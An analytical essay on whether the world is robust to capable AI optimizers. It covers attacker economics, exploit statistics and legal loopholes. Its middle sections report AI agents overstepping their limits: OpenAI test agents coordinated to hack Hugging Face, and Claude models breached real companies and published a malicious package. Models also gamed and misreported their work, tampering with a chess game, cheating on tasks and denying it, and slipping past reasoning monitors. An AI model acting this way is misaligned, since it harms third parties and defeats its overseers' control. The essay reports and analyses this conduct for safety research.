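Ben Pace (2019), in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, argued that AI research differs from other engineering because its goal is to build powerful optimizers. A mistake in an ordinary program usually makes it break or do something silly, but a mistake in an AI might lead it to pursue the wrong goal very competently. Pace compared this to a badly built bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers, and later brings down every other bridge as well. He concluded that developers must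 spend a lot of time on security beyond the time they spend making their systems useful.

Rohin Shah, whose views Pace was discussing, replied that developers should aim never to create powerful adversarial optimization. As long as they succeed, nothing is working against their precautions, so a very low failure rate matters more than the ability to withstand an attacker. The rate must be very low because a chance failure could lead to an adversary that is hard to correct. Shah assumed that AI would improve gradually, and he hoped that people would see failures well short of catastrophe and learn from them. He also expected capable systems to learn common-sense rules and therefore not to pursue a simple goal ruthlessly.

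Another commenter explained that Yudkowsky also wants developers never to build an adversary, but thinks that avoiding one is most of the difficulty. In Yudkowsky's view, a system that thinks very hard in unfamiliar ways will find loopholes even if it has no hostile aim. If Shah is right, however, common sense should mostly keep capable systems within bounds when they pursue ordinary goals, and lapses should be rare and correctable.

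### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. The instructions said that any other method would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. But about 700 of them joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had not agreed to take part in any test.

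The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents at work, and set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flags directly. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they inferred that a scorer would check how they had obtained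 each flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

An AI classifier sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack at its busiest. Some gave several.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
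| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure of general use | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely. They also found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help, but hoped to find something useful. This is close to what the fragile-world view predicts. Hugging Face was several steps removed from the task, and agents attacked it because access might be valuable.

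Shah's expectation about common-sense rules was less accurate. Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, so they had evidently learned the rules. One summed up its position as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered the email manipulative. But more than 90% of the agents established on the message board joined the attack. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

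The attackers reached private datasets, software repositories and some database records before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. But it had received a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from earlier agents crashed the internal system that later carried the message board. OpenAI investigated, replaced the system and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were leaving each other messages again within about a day.

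The investigation has limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact non-public information. The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer only seven questions and had six days on its premises. They relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents were copies of that model. Nearly all the rest were copies of a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Results from a prototype may not apply well to the models people use, but GPT-5.6 Sol was a public model, and its copies ran with its filters against hacking turned off.

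If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. The behaviour was therefore uncommon overall but almost universal among agents in contact with one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, deliberately produced a milder version of this pattern in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In the first round, with no earlier work to look at, 33% of agents cheated to pass an automated check. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Tests of single agents may therefore greatly understate what a group will do once one member finds a weakness.

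### Four incidents with Claude

The Hugging Face intrusion was not the only such incident. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. Anthropic reported a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

In all four cases, Claude was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The prompts said there was no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercises had left a connection open by mistake. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits.

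| Model | What it did | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name |
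| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library for Python software, and entered a security firm's live database | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was on a replica of the internet, then stopped when it realized its mistake |

The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. The model spent most of the session trying to publish its package, and at one point it looked for money to buy a phone number it needed to open an account. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them, and PyPI removed the package within an hour. These routine defences limited the damage, but one of the machines leaked the credentials that let the model into the database.

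Anthropic tested whether the model had honestly mistaken the internet for a simulation. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received from outside systems, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the responses to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged signs that the internet was real in about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic replayed parts of the session with stronger signs, the model mentioned the possibility more often but behaved much as before. It gave up its original route only when a message plainly stated that the machine was live on the public internet.

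Reminders became less effective as the model kept working. It stopped in 90% of replays when the last message it read was a reminder that it must not touch systems outside the task, but in 40% when the same reminder came three turns earlier.

Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that any of the four models had a goal beyond its exercise, tried to hide what it was doing, or worked with other agents. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. If the findings hold up, they support Coral's remark that optimization matters more than the adversary, because the model that took control of the security firm's database was trying to complete an exercise.

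A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases this serious. This suggests such cases are rare, but most of those runs probably gave the models little chance to attack anyone. Anthropic's attempts to recreate the situation are more informative. In an exercise that the models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The models always said first that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case, so Anthropic is unsure how far the result applies to real systems.

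### Cheating on ordinary tasks

The agents in all these incidents were doing a hacking exercise, so they may have been unusually ready to hack. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a cleaner test, in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, told models to win a game against the chess engine Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, and in 88% of its runs it tampered with the game, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted to tamper in 36% of 123 runs.

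The chess models, like many of the ExploitGym agents, had a goal that they could not reach honestly. Suppose that training rewards an agent only for passing, and that honest work passes with probability *s* and cheating with probability *c*. Cheating then pays whenever

*c* > *s*.

On an impossible task *s* is zero, so any chance of getting away with cheating is enough to favor it. Trained agents don't necessarily calculate like this, but the formula shows what developers can change. They can lower *c* by scoring more carefully, avoid impossible tasks in training and testing, and train agents to care about more than the score. Better models will raise *s* on any fixed set of tasks, but people are likely to give them harder ones.

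The broadest measurements come from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan published in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a large file another team was still using without reporting it. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

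| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models available cheated least, so the tendency does not simply grow with capability. This supports Pope's view that developers can train systems not to game their instructions. But the model that cheated most did so almost 80 times as often as the one that cheated least, so not every developer has done this. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, and their developers can't withdraw or correct the copies people already have.

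Anthropic has tested models on tasks they can complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox. Of these models, Mythos 5 was the most willing to leave the sandbox. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident, but such reasoning has generally become less common across its released models. More alignment training also reduced such reasoning on a separate test, which is further evidence that developers can influence these tendencies.

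Evidence from everyday use is rougher. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. About 79% describe no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% describe severe harm. Unauthorized access appears in 6.6%. People rarely post about agents that behaved well, so these figures show which kinds of harm occur but not how often. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more selective, listing 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and engaged in some form of deception.

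### How low a failure rate has to be

Shah's proposal depends on very low failure rates, and simple arithmetic shows how low. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *N* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8%, the chance of cheating in at least one of 100 runs is about 55%. In 1,000 runs it is almost certain. Most of this cheating is harmless, so the calculation matters more for serious failures. To keep the chance of any serious failure in a million runs below 1%, the rate of serious failures per run must be below about one in 100 million.

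Nobody can confirm such a rate by ordinary testing. A tester who sees no failures in *n* runs can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. Showing that *p* is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million runs without a failure, all resembling real use.

Monitoring can make up for some of this. If a monitor independently misses one serious failure in 100, the agents can fail 100 times as often for the same overall risk. But the monitor's failures may not be independent of the agents'. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the 2026 incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen worked reliably. The ones that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

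### What the agents were asked to do

*When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, calls the Hugging Face break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He thinks the fundamentals that security teams have relied on for three decades still decide the outcome. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* (2026) argues that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. Both are right about the immediate causes. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, and OpenAI had set its agents to work on attacks with their usual filters off.

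But faulty containment explains only how the agents could get out. OpenAI's instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one practice program, and nobody had mentioned Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that did not involve faulty containment. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on security tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

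The evidence therefore supports a limited form of the premise. Agents that can't reach a goal honestly often look for weaknesses in whatever stands between them and a passing score, and some also search other people's systems. There is much less evidence that capable AI systems do this on ordinary tasks they can complete, and the best recent models rarely do.

The limited harm is only weak evidence that the world is robust, because the agents had nothing to gain from causing damage. Those inside Hugging Face were looking for clues about a scorer, and most of them stopped running before the company shut out the rest. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but seldom about hiding from people. A thief or saboteur with the same access would have had good reasons to hide more carefully.

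## Why many weaknesses are never exploited

Ordinary people's accounts have been easy to break into for decades, yet most people have come to little harm. Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). About two billion people used the Internet at the time, and most ignored most of the security advice they received. In one survey, 90% reused passwords. About a fifth of users chose a pet's name or a significant date as a password, and 80% ran an out-of-date version of Flash, a common browser add-on. But fewer than 5% of users lost control of an account each year, according to estimates.

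Institutions have been lucky too. When the researcher Dan Kaminsky disclosed a serious flaw in the Internet's DNS servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses, almost half of the servers still lacked a fix, but no disaster followed.

The fact that many weaknesses are never exploited is the best observational evidence for the view that the world is robust. How strong this evidence is depends on why nobody exploited them, since some of the reasons might not apply to a capable AI.

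### One attacker and many targets

Security textbooks often begin with one defender, Alice, and one attacker who will try everything. Alice's defence against him is only as strong as its weakest link. If there are ten ways into her bank account, blocking nine of them won't keep him out.

Attackers are too few to target every user individually. Herley, in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, imagines two million cybercriminals, about a third of the number of software developers, and points out that users would still outnumber them a thousand to one. Most criminals therefore send the same attack to as many people as they can reach, without knowing who is careless or who has money. Against these attacks, users have a sum-of-effort defence, whose strength depends on everyone's combined effort. Careful users lower the return from attacking the whole crowd, which also protects careless ones.

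In a simplified form of Florêncio and Herley's model, the attacker's expected profit is

(1 − *s*) × *N* × *q* × *G* − *C*,

where *N* is the number of people he attacks, *q* the fraction who fall for it, *G* his gain from each of them, and *C* his total cost. The remaining term, *s*, is the chance that a bank or someone else stops the theft after the attack has worked.

Florêncio and Herley give the example of a customer whose bank account can be opened with the name of their dog. A neighbour could easily exploit this, but a criminal would have to learn the names of a million people's dogs, which would cost far more than the few accounts he could open are worth. His time is also limited, so he will ignore a modestly profitable method while a better one is available. As a result, criminals may never try the weakest point in a person's security.

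### When an attack pays

Suppose a criminal can attack one million people, one in a thousand falls for it, and each success brings him $200. He takes in $200,000. He loses $300,000 if each attempt costs $0.50 and makes $150,000 if each costs $0.05. He breaks even at $0.20 per attempt.

| Situation | Income | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 per target | $200,000 | $500,000 | −$300,000 |
| $0.05 per target | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
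| $0.05, and banks stop 80% of the thefts | $40,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |
| $0.05, and users' extra care cuts successes to 1 in 5,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |
| $0.05, and four criminals split each victim's money | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

The users are equally careless in the first two rows, but their weakness was worth exploiting only when an attack cost $0.05 instead of $0.50. A lack of attacks while they were expensive is therefore poor evidence that there will be few once they are cheap. An AI system that can look up a million dogs' names could lower the cost this much. The last three rows show how defenders or competition could cancel the effect.

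Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, separates attacks whose cost hardly grows with the number of victims from attacks that need work on each victim. The second kind is profitable only against people with unusually valuable assets, so most users never see it. According to Roitzsch's 2010 slides on that paper, *Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, personalizing a mass attack might make it 4.5 times as productive, but this would be worthwhile only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each target. The limit is so low because mass attacks earn almost nothing per message. Where a success is worth more, as in the example above, there is much more room for AI to make personalized attacks profitable.

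The same reasoning applies to software that few people use. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* summarizes a model from Carlini and colleagues' *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. Suppose a program has 2,000 users and an attacker could take $10 from each. Nobody would spend $50,000 to earn $20,000, but at a cost of $1,000 the attack makes $19,000. Thousands of niche programs that were too small to attack could become worthwhile targets, many of which no one checks for flaws.

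Even when an attack takes little effort, the criminal must still find the right victims. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and he needs one success in 20 attempts, he must find signs that are about 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest. Tests for disease rarely come close to this. Herley cites mammograms, where a positive result is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. But if attempts take so little effort that one success in 2,000 is enough, signs that are five times as common will do.

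A thief who has stolen a bank password must still get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves rely on money mules, people who receive a stolen payment, often without knowing it is stolen, and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. A thief can use each mule only once or twice. If he has enough mules for 1,000 accounts, another million passwords earn him nothing. Herley thinks this shortage of mules is why stolen bank credentials sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. AI that only made passwords easier to steal would hardly help him.

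Criminals do find ways around this kind of obstacle. Herley mentioned one possible strategy, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It has since become a large criminal business. The security company VulnCheck (2026) found that 56.4% of the flaws that ransomware groups used in 2025 first came to light because attackers were already using them.

### How many published flaws attackers use

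Companies can't fix every flaw at once, so they want to know which ones attackers will use. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within a year of its publication. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study of the system's performance, covers 237,687 published flaws. Only about 6% had ever shown signs of exploitation. Half of those showed such signs in at most 0.02% of organizations, and fewer than 5% did in more than 10% of organizations.

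A newer count is lower than Cyentia's 6%. The security company Root Evidence (2026) found confirmed exploitation of 3,769 of the 253,912 flaws published from 2018 to July 2026, or 1.48%. The share stayed below 2.2% in every full year, although the yearly number of published flaws grew 2.5 times. Part of the difference probably comes from different definitions, since Cyentia counted observed activity of any kind. Recent flaws have also had less time to attract attackers.

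A small share of flaws can still do a lot of damage. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) says that attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of the cases in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, more than by any other route. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure of 24.6% for the incidents the security company handled in 2025. In 43.9% of those incidents, the attacker logged in to a real account that had no second login check.

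Attackers often don't need new flaws. Cyentia found that 38% of exploitation attempts used flaws published more than ten years earlier. Most unused flaws may be useless, or criminals may already have as many as they need. If criminals already have enough, an attacker who wanted to do more damage than they do would have many more flaws to use. We can't tell from exploitation rates alone which explanation is true, but OpenAI built working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, which suggests that attackers could use far more flaws than they do.

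### Exploitation since AI began finding flaws

AI has greatly increased the number of known flaws, but attackers' use of them has grown much more slowly. According to VulnCheck's figures in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), the number of newly published flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number newly confirmed as exploited rose 10%, to 495. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%.

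Garrity also traced 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. About 200 new flaws came under attack within a month of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Garrity concludes that AI has had a real but modest effect, and that claims about it go beyond the evidence.

The evidence on whether attackers are getting faster is mixed. The median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. But the share with signs of exploitation by the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. In Verizon's data, the median time defenders took to install a fix rose from 32 days to 43. Google's separate count of exploited flaws grew faster than VulnCheck's, with more in the first eight months of 2026 than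 in all of 2025.

These data are some evidence that finding more flaws does not automatically lead to more attacks. They are weaker evidence about what attackers will do with AI, because the flaws in Garrity's sample came mostly from defenders, who report what they find. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI keeps it secret, and investigators who later discover the attack may never learn how he found it. Developers also restricted the strongest models during this period.

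Criminals' use of AI was still crude in 2025. CIO Dive reports that the number of published exploits rose 16.5% that year, largely because of AI-written code, and that much of this code did not work. Counts of exploited flaws also don't measure financial losses, which could rise sharply while the counts stayed flat, for example if AI helped criminals deceive people rather than break software.

### Fraud as a running cost

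Payment companies show that an industry can keep operating despite weaknesses it knows about. In 2011 Florêncio and Herley noted that researchers had declared Chip and PIN, the system behind many bank cards, "broken". It was still handling several hundred million transactions a day with manageable fraud. The *s* in the formula above represents the bank's own checks, which protect customers whose other defences have failed.

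A fraud-prevention consultant commenting on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* argued that if security experts were right, the financial system would be about to collapse. In the consultant's account, companies buy some protection against fraud but not the elaborate kind that experts recommend. A hundredfold rise in losses would put them out of business, but they consider such a rise very unlikely.

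Proponents of the fragile-world view can question that last judgement because it assumes that the number and skill of fraudsters will not suddenly increase. The example of the million targets shows that a fall in the cost of attacks could bring many more attempts at once. Companies can respond by checking or delaying more payments, but this would inconvenience honest customers. Another commenter pointed out that PayPal did not expect fraud when it started and owed much of its success to learning how to fight it.

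*The Iterated Weakest Link* gives a more formal reason for tolerating some losses. A defender faces many possible threats, each with its own countermeasure, and does not know which the attackers will choose. Paying for every countermeasure may cost more than it saves, so it can be rational to let some attacks succeed and then spend money defending against the kinds that occur. This works for card fraud because each loss is small, banks can refund it, and the next theft will probably resemble the last. It would be a terrible policy against an attack that could destroy the defender the first time it succeeded.

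Some security experts have been too pessimistic about finance. In 2010 Brian Snow, formerly of the US National Security Agency, told a university audience that a "security meltdown" was "long weeks to short months at best" away, and asked whether a bank failure would be the wake-up call. No meltdown on that scale came. Schneier, who knew Snow, suspected in *Brian Snow Sows Cyber Fears* (2010) that Snow had meant something narrower than the headline implied.

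### Accident rates and attackers who adapt

An engineer who knows how often a pump has failed can estimate how often it will fail next year. The same reasoning can go badly wrong for attacks, which may not stay rare just because they have been rare. Brown and Cox (2011) explain why in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, which criticizes a common formula that multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do.

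Unlike an earthquake, an attack may depend on how likely people think it is. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. He chooses the middle one, so the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen.

Even a secret estimate can mislead if the attacker will learn more before he acts. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills one million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. If the attacker knows only what the defender knows, he picks B. But if he can find out in advance whether B would work, he uses B when it would (60% of the time)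 and otherwise tries A.

| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker can't test B | Expected deaths if he can |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The second figure for "everything on B" is 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000. The defender's best plan changes even though every starting probability is the same. Brown and Cox add, in reply to a critic, that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be worse than useless when the terrorists know things the analysts do not.

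Scores that predict which flaws attackers will use can help companies choose what to fix. Cyentia found that companies could deal with 80% of exploited flaws by fixing only those with at least a 10% predicted chance of exploitation. This is good advice against criminals who behave as they did before. But the scores are public, and a more careful attacker could choose a low-scoring flaw because companies are likely to have left it open.

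An attacker may also wait, as Brown and Cox describe, until his chance of success is high enough. The more patient he is, the longer he waits and the more likely he is to succeed when he acts. A long period without attacks may therefore mean either that nobody wants to attack or that somebody is still waiting.

Even so, serious attacks have been much rarer than the opportunities for them, and adaptation alone cannot explain that. Few people want to cause mass harm, and probably few of those have the skill, money and patience to do it. Attackers, unlike pumps, can also be deterred. In another version of the example, the attacker can test both plans, and he gives up in the 28% of cases where neither would work. Brown and Cox suggest that defenders can use this by letting attackers know about their countermeasures. But he still succeeds 72% of the time, so telling attackers about the defences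 helps to discourage them only if the defences are good enough.

These explanations are more about the attackers than about how strong the targets are. They give good reason to expect that people will keep exploiting only a small share of the available weaknesses, but much less reason to expect the same of an AI with different aims and abilities.

### An attacker that does not need a profit

Florêncio and Herley left out attackers who want revenge or fame, who know their victims, or who pursue one target for a long time. Herley also says that if the gain is infinite or the cost is zero, profit no longer limits attacks and "Alice can neglect no defense". He thinks neither ever happens in crime. Defenders of the fragile-world view reply that a capable optimizer may come close enough to these conditions, because it need not seek a profit, does not fear arrest, and can work without sleep.

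The reply is right about profit, but the attack that lost the criminal $300,000 also gave him control of 1,000 accounts. An attacker who wanted the accounts for some other purpose might be willing to pay $300 for each. It could also keep trying on people who had resisted. With 1,000 unrelated methods, each of which worked on one person in a thousand and cost $0.05 per attempt, it would eventually reach about 63% of the crowd for $50 a person. Against such an attacker, the sum-of-effort defence becomes a weakest-link defence again.

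The economics of crime have never done much to protect some targets. A determined government could have reason to put its full effort into attacking a power grid's control room, whether or not anyone could make money from it. The fragile-world view depends most on targets like this, where one successful attack does great harm, and we can learn little about them from how rarely criminals rob ordinary people.

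An optimizer would still face limits, because its computing power, money and time are finite and it could be caught. An AI that does not fear arrest may still fail if people shut it down or cut off its access. Mass attacks are especially easy to notice. An attacker working through 1,000 methods would give banks and software makers 1,000 chances to detect it and respond. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to watch for attackers, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on them through 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. Herley proposes a similar defense, filling banks with fake accounts that waste a thief's effort. Wasted effort would matter less to a tireless attacker, but any fake account it touched could expose it.

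Detection works less well against attackers who make few attempts or practise on copies of the target. Schneier also expects monitoring by AI companies to matter less as people run powerful models on their own machines.

Access is another limit, and tirelessness doesn't remove it. Suppose an attacker must get past *n* independent barriers, and each lets through a fraction *p* of attempts. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

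1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*.

If six barriers each stop 90% of attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets past all six is about 0.1% for 1,000 attempts and about 63% for a million. Three more barriers bring the chance for a million attempts back down to about 0.1%. Defenders can therefore offset a thousandfold increase in attempts with a few more barriers, provided that the barriers are independent and the attacker learns nothing from its failures. A skilled attacker, however, will look for a single flaw that gets it past several barriers at once.

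Many actions also require a person or device in a particular place. Reading a screen over its owner's shoulder takes a person or a camera nearby, and doing it to a million people takes far more of them than doing it to one. Moving stolen money takes mules, and laboratory work takes equipment, materials and people. Software can control some machines directly, but for much of the other work an AI would have to pay, deceive or persuade people, who can refuse, make mistakes or report it. How strongly this limits an AI depends on how easily it could influence people and on whether the institutions they work in have weaknesses.

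## Whether markets, laws, minds and living things can be attacked like software

Most of the evidence for a fragile world comes from software and games. Unlike software or a game, a country has no specification for an attacker to read and no copy to practise on. The most common objection to the fragile-world view is therefore that skill at breaking programs is a poor guide to how easily anyone could break an economy, a government or a population.

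Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a long blog essay on AI risk, makes a precise version of the objection. The author thinks that examples from hacking carry over to systems that are deterministic or can be simulated efficiently, such as code and games, but doubts that they carry over to forms of manipulation no one has imagined or to plans made of strange steps in the physical world. In one scenario the essay criticizes, an AI throws cupcakes at a puppy in a carefully heated room, and a civil war breaks out in Brazil a few days later. Planning that would require a far more accurate model of the world than the author thinks anyone can build.

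### Five features of software

Five features make software unusually easy to attack, and other systems have them to different degrees.

1. Exact rules. A program does what its code makes it do, so a searcher can work out in advance what an input will cause.
2. Cheap private trials. An attacker can run the program on his own machine and fail as often as he likes.
3. Identical copies. An exploit that works on one copy works on the rest.
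4. Effects that repeat at once. An attacker can hit a million machines before anyone reacts.
5. Slow repair. Many users go on running a flawed version long after a fix exists.

An attacker can find a weakness more easily when a system has exact rules and trying an attack takes little effort. He can do more damage when the system has identical copies and attacks take effect immediately, and he can continue for longer when repair is slow.

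| System | Exact rules | Cheap private trials | Identical copies | Effects at once | Slow repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used software | yes | yes | yes | yes | days for browsers, years for some routers |
| Tax law | partly, since judges interpret it | on paper only | yes, within a country | no | often years |
| Share markets | for trading, not for prices | no | no | yes | fast where repair is profitable |
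| Minds | no | on paid volunteers | no, but people respond alike | no | most effects fade within months |
| Living populations | no | slow | only clones and some crops | no | generations, or a new crop |
| Physical work | partly | no, each takes days | no | no | depends on who notices |

### Laws and financial rules

Schneier applied the security mindset to rules of every kind in his book *A Hacker's Mind* (2023). He defines a hack as something that a system allows but its designers neither foresaw nor wanted. In *Hacking the Tax Code* (2020), an essay on his website Schneier on Security, he describes the tax code as an algorithm that computes the tax owed from a year's finances, with loopholes as its vulnerabilities and avoidance strategies as the exploits. Thousands of tax lawyers and accountants look for more loopholes for a living.

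Every taxpayer in a country faces the same rules, so a loophole that works for one works for everybody who can afford the advice. Closing a loophole can take years. Google, Apple and other companies avoided US tax with a scheme called the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, which relied on how the laws of several countries interacted. Ireland closed its part of the scheme to new users in 2015 but let existing users continue until the end of 2020. Congress took two years to correct even an obvious drafting error in the 2017 US tax law, which left families of dead soldiers with tax bills of $10,000 or more.

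Regulators can act faster than legislatures. The 2017 US tax law capped the deduction for local property tax from 2018, and some people thought of paying their 2018 tax in 2017 to avoid the cap. The IRS said before the end of 2017 that this mostly would not work.

Law also differs from software because people apply it. A computer runs whatever its code permits, but a court can reject a trick it has never seen before and take back the gains. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory, a US taxpayer, cut her tax bill by creating a company, passing shares through it and dissolving it six days later. This followed the wording of the law, but in 1935 the Supreme Court made her pay the tax anyway because the company had no business purpose.

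AI systems can already search tax law for loopholes to some extent. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) report in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* that a language model produced an apparently novel US tax strategy. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that exposed a loophole in a test case. Its main bottleneck was translating legal rules into exact form, which even the larger language models of the time did not do well enough. Models have improved a lot since. The legal scholar Scott Shapiro argued in *Posting Through the Singularity* (November 2026) that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do, because they take the rules more seriously than the people who wrote them.

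Schneier worries most about how fast AI could find loopholes. In *New Book*, his announcement of *A Hacker's Mind*, he says that institutions that deal with loopholes developed when only people were looking for them, and could not cope with an AI that found hundreds in financial regulation. Suppose advisers find 30 loopholes a year and officials close 30. If AI raises the number found to 300 and officials still close 30, the stock of open loopholes grows by 270 a year, unless courts can strike down whole families of them, as the rule in Gregory's case does. AI can also overload the process for fixing the rules. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* that the tax authorities are receiving an overwhelming number of public comments on draft regulations, many written by AI.

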